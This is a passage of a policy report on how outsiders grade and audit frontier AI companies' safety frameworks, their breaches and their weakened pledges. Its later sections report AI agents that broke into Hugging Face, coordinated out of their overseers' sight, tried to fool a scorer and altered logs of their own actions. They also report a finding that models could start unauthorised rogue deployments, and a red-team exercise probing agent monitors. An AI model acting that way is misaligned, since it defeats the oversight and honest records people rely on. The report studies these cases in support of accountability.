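The paper illustrates the rubric only on five invented frameworks. It also acknowledges that many of the criteria require personal judgement, which limits how many people could credibly use them. This would make it harder for a government to hire its own graders.

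### The SaferAI study

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, later graded real frameworks in much greater detail. Stelling and colleagues published the study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. For each score, they give the supporting passage, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Their explanations total more than 100,000 words and cover just over 100 pages of company text.

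The criteria adapt risk management from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Graders can award 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to distinguish a company that never mentions a subject from one that barely mentions it.

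One criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of risk it covers. The company can describe a scenario instead of giving a number, and it can use different measures for different risks, such as economic damage for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons. A framework that never raises the subject gets 0%. A brief mention with almost no detail gets 10%, and a partial answer with sparse detail gets 25%. All twelve companies scored below 25%, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

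OpenAI, for example, only partly defines unacceptable risk. Its definition of severe harm, which refers to thousands of deaths, specifies how bad an outcome must be for OpenAI to track it, but not how likely that outcome may become before OpenAI considers the risk too high.

The graders then combine the scores using weights. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a page of scores from mid-2025 with the same structure, makes it possible to work out how much a single criterion counts. Coverage of the risks known from the literature made up half of a group of criteria, that group made up 40% of risk identification, and risk identification made up a quarter of the total:

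0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% of the overall score

Raising a company from 25% to 50% on this criterion adds 1.25 points to its overall score. Other criteria count for far less. For example, the criterion on whether outside testers had the right expertise to find new hazards was worth about 0.5% of the total.

A promise that a company "may consider" an action scores lower than a promise to take it. Stelling and colleagues argue that one purpose of a framework is to decide how the company will respond to a danger before it arises, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan first. For some criteria, a company can instead earn the points by having a third party verify what it actually does.

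One objection to this rule is that it rewards overpromising. A company that admits it doesn't know how it will respond to a new capability scores lower than one that makes a bold promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. The rule still makes sense if the aim is to hold companies to account, but the score then partly measures how easy a promise is to check rather than how careful the company is.

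One researcher gave initial scores on three of the dimensions and another on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. The four discussed disagreements until few remained, so the final scores do not show how far apart the graders were at the start. Because different people gave the initial scores, differences between the governance scores and the others may partly reflect differences between the two graders.

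| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
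| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all peers combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows the score for a company that adopted the best-scoring provision from any of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The study's abstract gives 51% because it uses 28% as the combined best score for analysis and evaluation. But 28% is OpenAI's score alone in that category, so 54% is probably correct.

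Governance has the most room for quick improvement. The combined score is 75% and the median is 20%, which suggests that good provisions exist but most companies have not copied them. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk is 0%, and seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit, though neither measure requires a scientific breakthrough. For some other provisions, companies have no example to copy. No company commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk it hasn't thought of, and none publishes estimates of how likely or how severe its risk scenarios are.

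The scores are low partly because the benchmark sets a high standard. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and point out that the industries they borrowed it from have had decades of practice. The score measures how many of a mature industry's documented procedures a company has committed to, so 34% doesn't mean the company is a third of the way to safety.

### What the SaferAI scores leave out

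The study scores whether a commitment is present, which is only part of an adequacy review. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds but set them so high that a dangerous model stays below them. It could also earn points for promising an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor. Stelling and colleagues state that their method cannot detect either problem.

The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues mention xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had committed to share. A company will score too low if it has good internal practices but a thin framework, or too high if it publishes a detailed framework and ignores it. They conclude that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

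Anthropic has also since replaced the document that received the top score of 34%. The study graded version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes version 3.0, released in February 2026, as a substantial update, so the score may not be a good guide to the current text. SaferAI did not grade the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, because the older policy was more comprehensive.

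SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it graded, G42's, which came third overall and second on governance, ahead of companies many times its size. The study discloses this involvement. The high scores don't necessarily mean that the graders were lenient, since a framework written with help from the people who designed the criteria will naturally cover the topics in the criteria. Readers can check the published quotations and reasoning for each score. Still, SaferAI would have been more clearly independent if it had left G42 out of the ranking or had somebody else score it.

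### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

The SaferAI study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

The two raters assessed different things. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and collected public information on what they were doing. In a July 2025 copy of the site, Google DeepMind scored 13% on sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities, and 26% on planning for dangerous capabilities. Meta scored zero on both. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had also covered everything a company published, but the later study covered only the framework. Stelling and colleagues explain that a research paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework is a standing commitment, and that counting other publications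 could unfairly favor large companies, which publish more.

Judged on its text alone, Meta's framework has some strengths. It describes threat scenarios for each catastrophe it aims to prevent, including an AI system that breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. It also makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta may well have written the more specific document while Google DeepMind did more of the safety work.

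The reversal is also small. Meta leads by one point on identification, six on analysis and three on governance, while Google DeepMind leads by seven on treatment. Averaged over the four dimensions, Meta is about 0.75 points ahead. One step on a single criterion can be worth 1.25 points, so scoring Google DeepMind one step higher on one such criterion would have changed the order. SaferAI's result is best read as a tie. That still disagrees with the 15-point gap on AI Lab Watch, mostly because the two assessments differ in scope.

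Scores can also change over time for reasons that are hard to identify. In the mid-2025 scores, Meta received 33% on risk identification and Google DeepMind 17%. In the later study, they scored 23% and 22%. Google DeepMind revised its framework in between, which may explain its rise. Meta's ten-point fall could come from a change in the text of its framework or from a stricter reading of it, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

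Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, although he thought the numbers were much better than nothing. One reader asked him what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. SaferAI has a better answer for individual criteria because it defines each step of its scale, but the question still applies to overall scores.

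### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts assign the grades in its *AI Safety Index*. The newest edition (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. They organised the evidence into grading sheets and sent these to seven reviewers.

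The reviewers were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. All seven volunteered. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and could weight the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

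| Company | Published framework? | Safety frameworks domain | Overall grade and score | Overall grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F (0.65) | D |
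| DeepSeek | No | F | F (0.47) | D |
| Mistral | No | F | F (0.33) | Not graded |

The scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. One passage of the report gives OpenAI a C+, but the tables give it a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Institute seems to round scores down to the nearest grade, which is consistent with the C.

The frameworks domain takes its four headings from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence, but the panel gave its own grades. It still placed Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, reversing SaferAI's order. A wider range of indicators can't explain the reversal this time, because both raters used the same four headings. The difference could be due to the panel grading newer versions of the frameworks, or to its members being free to decide which features mattered most.

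The grade in this domain reflects more than a company's published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework but got a D-, because the reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing relevant commitments. xAI had a framework and got a D, only one step higher, because the reviewers found that it named nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. SaferAI's study, by contrast, could only include companies that had a framework.

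The panel's written comments are more useful than the letter grades. Reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, that Google DeepMind has no clear decision-maker or audit, and that hardly any thresholds are quantitative. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause. Reviewers in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already made several of these complaints, finding that companies lacked independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

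A reviewer on an expert panel can recognise a weak threshold that a checklist would accept, but outsiders can't easily check the panel's grades. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that the panel split between a B and a D. The reviewers received 333 sets of evidence (37 indicators for each of nine companies) about a month before publication. They disagreed about how to treat missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

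The Institute relies on what companies disclose and has to assume their official reports are true. It does not grade how well they protect model weights, because they rarely publish enough to judge. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the scores do not certify any model's safety in use.

### How far public documents can take a small team

A small team can best defend a finding that something is missing from a framework. SaferAI, for example, found that no framework contains a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Outsiders can check this without inside access, and a company could refute it by pointing to a single sentence in its framework. Such findings are also the easiest for a company to act on.

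Large gaps between companies are fairly reliable as well. SaferAI and the Institute's panel both put Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks first and second. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the raters are not fully independent. The Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and takes some of its material on safety research from AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, also co-wrote the Cambridge review. All the scorecards may therefore have overlooked the same important issues.

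Keeping the scores up to date is harder. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, and nobody was obliged to take over. According to the Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the percentages in its study may be out of date. Outsiders can compare two versions of a framework and see that a promise is gone, but Stelling and colleagues note that it's hard to tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company publishes a changelog and explains its changes.

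None of these exercises is a full adequacy review. To judge whether OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is low enough, for example, a grader would need evidence about what novices can do with a model just below the threshold and how well the safeguards work above it. Four careful readers cannot get that evidence from the published frameworks, but they can work out what to ask for. SaferAI identified hundreds of specific gaps in its 780 explanations, and its criteria resemble parts of the EU Code of Practice. The AI Office, which unlike SaferAI has the legal standing to question the companies, could ask them about these gaps.

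## Breaches and weakened commitments found from public records

Grading a framework shows what a company has promised, but checking whether it kept the promise usually takes internal records. Sometimes two public documents are enough. Journalists, campaigners and a few volunteers have used such documents to catch companies that published something late or not at all, released a model outside their own limits, or rewrote a pledge.

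### Missing and late documents

Outsiders can most easily check whether a promised document exists. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed on 7 February, days before the deadline, bringing the total to twenty signatories. On 19 February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, announced that most of the original sixteen signatories had fallen short of some part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

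Few of the companies that lacked a published framework have since released one. Nvidia, which an early copy of METR's index lists as having none, has now published one. But METR's count of frameworks stayed at twelve between March and December 2025. In December, 01.AI and MiniMax still had none, and neither did four of the original signatories. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had still not published one by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Any of these companies could refute the finding by linking to a published framework, so it is about as solid as outside evidence gets, though it doesn't show whether they have unpublished rules.

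xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and about a week later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the gap. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Google and OpenAI had at least tested their models and documented the results even when their cards were late, and that xAI had not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called it "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, as Futurism reported. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, about six weeks after the release. It filled the gap, but a card published in August cannot by itself settle what xAI had tested by July.

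Google's delay in publishing a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a longer dispute. It released the model on 25 March 2025 without one. By 9 April Google had told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. A short model card followed that month. On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card without naming them, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In late August British parliamentarians accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI (2025) published. They objected to the delay and to Google's refusal to tell journalists whether government bodies such as AISI had tested the model.

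PauseAI argues that Google's late report broke the spirit of the Seoul commitments and that its refusal to answer broke the text of paragraph VIII. The second complaint is stronger because the paragraph's wording, "how, if at all," is permissive but still calls for an answer. Google denied breaking any commitment. Its spokesperson told TIME that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This answered the parliamentarians' main question five months after the model's release, but without dates or findings.

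### Rules that companies may have broken

In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Few companies set numerical limits. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The scorecard AI Lab Watch identified the mismatch, and Drew reported it around the end of September in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

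xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a coding model. The wording contains no such exception, as the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own. This is the clearest breach that outsiders have found, because both the rule and the figure came from xAI. It may not be a very important one. The same post calls the limits "near-meaningless", and a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored exactly that.

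The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI depended on how one provision of OpenAI's safety framework is read. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* presents this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. For models at this level, the framework requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and therefore violated California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow their frameworks and bars misleading statements about compliance.

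OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. Gallagher reports that two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the passage and found no ambiguity. OpenAI's reading is also hard to apply, because the company says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and so can't be confident that a model lacks it. To its credit, OpenAI explained its interpretation in the system card at release, so critics could check it.

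The two sides disagreed mostly about what the framework required. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. Using public documents, the Midas Project could make a credible accusation within a week of the release, but it had no authority to decide whether its reading was correct.

In a third case, the facts are in doubt. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google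 released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro before its release. The timing makes this plausible, but the score is weak evidence because a model can also do much better on such tests when it has longer to think. Google's internal records would show which model Deep Think used.

### Pledges that companies rewrote

A company can also change a commitment instead of breaking it. xAI's February 2025 *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* gave "X% (e.g. 15%)" as the threshold on a test of practical virology, on which the average expert scored 22.1%. xAI wrote that it would choose the tests and set the real thresholds later. Critics quoted two deployment limits from the August version: the MASK limit and a requirement that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Both measure how a model behaves, whereas the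 draft's virology test measured what a model knows, which matters if someone gets past its refusals. Moving away from the 15% figure broke no promise, since xAI had offered it only as an example, but it made the final version weaker than readers of the draft might have expected.

Anthropic itself announced a far more consequential change to its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

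Anthropic (2026) said in a blog post that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes more of this passage. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

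This argument is coherent, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Gallagher cites two analysts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason for dropping the strict pledge. He wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but outsiders cannot check that. If he is right about the pressure, a strict pledge can make a company's test results less trustworthy. Readers of the published policy would not see that effect, though they could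 see that the pledge was dropped.

The legal effect was probably small. Anthropic had written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed policy containing the pause commitment was voluntary. If so, Anthropic could drop its best-known promise without changing the document that California law covers. Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns on this issue, and Anthropic may see the relationship between the two documents differently.

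Companies other than Anthropic also weakened such pledges, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the changes across the industry "moving the goalposts", Axios reported.

### Sixteen companies and their White House promises

All these cases began when somebody noticed something odd, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked companies' commitments systematically. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the US government on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator with sufficient evidence.

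The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Protection of model weights did worst of all the commitments, and eleven companies scored zero on it. The abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, while the body of the paper gives 22.9%. The other results support the lower figure. The commitment has three indicators. Three companies met two of them, and the remaining two companies must have met one each:

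(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (16 × 3) = 8/48 = 16.7%

A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. So the 53% measures how much relevant evidence companies publish, and is only a rough guide to how many promises they kept.

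Even yes-or-no questions left a lot of room for judgement. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 75.6%. If two people each awarded points at random 53% of the time, they would agree on about half the items. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as the promise to "advance privacy". They discussed each disputed item until they agreed, and published the final scores with their reasons.

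### What outsiders miss

| Case | Public records compared | Time until someone raised it publicly | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul frameworks | The deadline and companies' publications | About a week | Whether companies have unpublished rules |
| Grok 4 | The release and the missing card | About a week | When xAI ran its tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The release, the missing report and the later card | About two weeks | When AISI tested the model and what it found |
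| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI's framework and model card | About five weeks, to press coverage | Who approved the release, and on what grounds |
| Deep Think | Test scores and two release dates | At least a week | Which model Google was running |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's framework and system card | Within a week | How well the model can work alone |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Two versions of one policy | The same day | Whether pressure had affected earlier decisions |

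Outsiders quickly noticed when a document was missing, its wording had changed, or a company published a figure that contradicted its own rule. None of these cases involved a badly run test or a decision that bypassed the responsible committee. It is unclear how common such failures are, because companies don't normally publish the records that would expose them. A specialist can sometimes spot a weak test in a company's report, as Reed and colleagues did with missing human baselines, but only if the report describes the test in enough detail.

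These cases can't be used to calculate a rate of breaches, because they include only the breaches that were detected. Breaches are also easier to detect when a company makes specific promises and publishes detailed reports. If xAI had left the MASK limit out of its framework, or the score out of its model card, AI Lab Watch would have had nothing to compare. Public criticism can therefore encourage companies to promise less, or more vaguely. There are few watchdogs, and they have mostly looked at the best-known American developers, so the lack of a similar case against Naver or Amazon is poor evidence that either company follows its framework.

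### Change logs and dated archives

Better records would make some of this work easier. Anthropic keeps its old policies online and offers redlines, copies with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment. Readers had to compare the old and new texts themselves or rely on someone else's summary. A redline of such a thorough rewrite might have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have published a readable list of every commitment it removed, with the reason for each.

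xAI's framework has gone through at least four dated versions and a change of name. After the draft and the August 2025 text came a Frontier AI Framework of 31 December 2025, written to comply with California's law, and another version dated 30 June 2026. The dates let a reviewer establish which text applied when xAI released a given model.

Outsiders can't rely on a company's own archive, because the company can edit or remove it. Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire documents or bury them in their websites. Google's change to its model card on 28 April 2025 is easy to miss without a copy of the earlier version. Open Terms Archive, an independent project, shows that routine copying is feasible: since November 2025, it has checked 56 sets of terms from 12 generative AI services twice a day. The same method would work for safety frameworks and system cards, and would cost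 little compared with an audit.

Archives can only preserve what companies publish. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies should report what they have done about it. A company could also publish a dated entry for each major release, listing the safety framework version in force, the thresholds the model reached, the safeguards it triggered and any exceptions made. If xAI had published such an entry for Grok Code Fast 1, it would have had to disclose its exemption for coding models before anyone else discovered it.

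## Reviews carried out with access to company systems and records

Some evidence is never made public. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Three outside researchers later read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

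Access to a company's records can change the explanation of an incident. But so far, companies have given such access mostly to people who examine models, and seldom to anyone checking whether the company follows its safety framework.

### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt joined them on contract from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. OpenAI first offered two days at the end of July, then invited the researchers back twice in August to fill gaps in the data that they had pointed out in two draft reports. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

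The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems, which continued after 13 July. The researchers could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes. A review of OpenAI's safety framework would need to cover all of these.

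OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. The transcripts included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The team also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

The team could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could read what the agents had done, but could not rerun that model with different instructions to see what would have changed its behaviour. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset.

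Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers, but not the messages in which they planned it. Wijk and colleagues worked out from those messages that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The agents that joined recognised that the attack was outside their task. The test also contributed, because some of its tasks could be passed only by cheating. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way.

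Adherence reviews rely heavily on logs, and some of the agents under review tried to falsify theirs. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in places. The alterations the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but the researchers could not rule out subtler alterations.

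### What the extra visits added

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were a poor basis for estimating how common the behaviour was, because agents that stayed out of the attack were less likely to be included. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any contact with the board. The team could then estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board had joined the attack.

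They also checked whether the new set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. The second figure has a margin of about six points either way from chance alone:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.06

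This check is a good model for other reviews. A reviewer with two overlapping sets of records can draw items from one and look for them in the other to test a company's claim that it has handed over everything relevant.

There was too much material for three people to read in six days, as many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The team therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and these produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The researchers expect that they did not catch every error. They also found that their agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read, which could make those agents' conduct look better than it was.

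The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying, but acknowledge that they might have missed it. A model from another developer might have been safer, at least for checking a sample of the work, but using one would have required OpenAI to let confidential transcripts leave its systems.

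This way of working also made the team dependent on OpenAI's generosity. The $400,000 in credits comes to more than $22,000 per researcher per day on site. OpenAI also raised the team's limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

### Who controlled the report

OpenAI agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The researchers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model.

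The researchers were free to say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers know when something is missing, even if they cannot learn what it is.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers. They write in a footnote that this also affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their substantive claims. A company can therefore influence a review even if it removes nothing from the text.

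### Reviews of developers' risk reports

METR has also reviewed risk reports, in which a developer sets out how much danger it thinks its models pose and why it considers its safeguards sufficient. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage, where a model covertly acts against the people running it. METR says it received non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It also drew on its own earlier measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete.

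This review used internal documents, written answers and interviews, which differ in strength as evidence. Documents written before the review began are harder to tailor to the reviewer than answers written for the reviewer. Interviews help the reviewer decide what to ask for next, but their reliability depends on the candour of the people Anthropic made available.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since then, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio, the biosecurity group that wrote the virology test discussed earlier, has published a pilot review of another report.

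A reviewer can also attack the safeguards that a risk report relies on. In an exercise that METR (2026) described in March, an outside tester working with Anthropic tried to get harmful actions past the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The public can't check that judgement, because the full 26-page report on the exercise went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff received a copy, with parts removed. There are good reasons not to publish a guide to evading a company's monitoring, but a second outside body could have read the report in confidence.

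METR's largest exercise covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes it as the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "minimal rogue deployment", in which a model runs without permission for purposes of its own. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion from published frameworks, because it depends on the companies' internal permissions and monitoring. Because the finding applies to several competitors, no company had to volunteer for bad publicity alone, which may make it easier for companies to agree to joint studies than to individual ones.

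### Government testing before release

UK AISI mostly examines the models themselves. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks trying by hand to draw out more of the model's ability. The most serious cases get several weeks of testing by a full team of experts, sometimes including trials of how much the model helps people.

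A model that raised concerns at every tier could need more than a month of testing. If a developer gives testers two weeks before release, they may have time only for the automated tests, which AISI describes as having low accuracy. AISI also did not know how reliably passing the first tier predicts passing the others, so a brief outside test of every new model could miss a dangerous one.

AISI used practice tasks to work out how to get the best performance from a model, then measured that performance on separate tasks. If testers had used the same tasks for both, they could have tuned their methods to those tasks and overestimated the model. As a government body, AISI could also use sensitive information about real attackers that a private evaluator would not have. It still considered the science of evaluation too immature to certify any system as safe.

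The UK's AISI tests models before release because developers agree to it. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both AISI and the US CAISI, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

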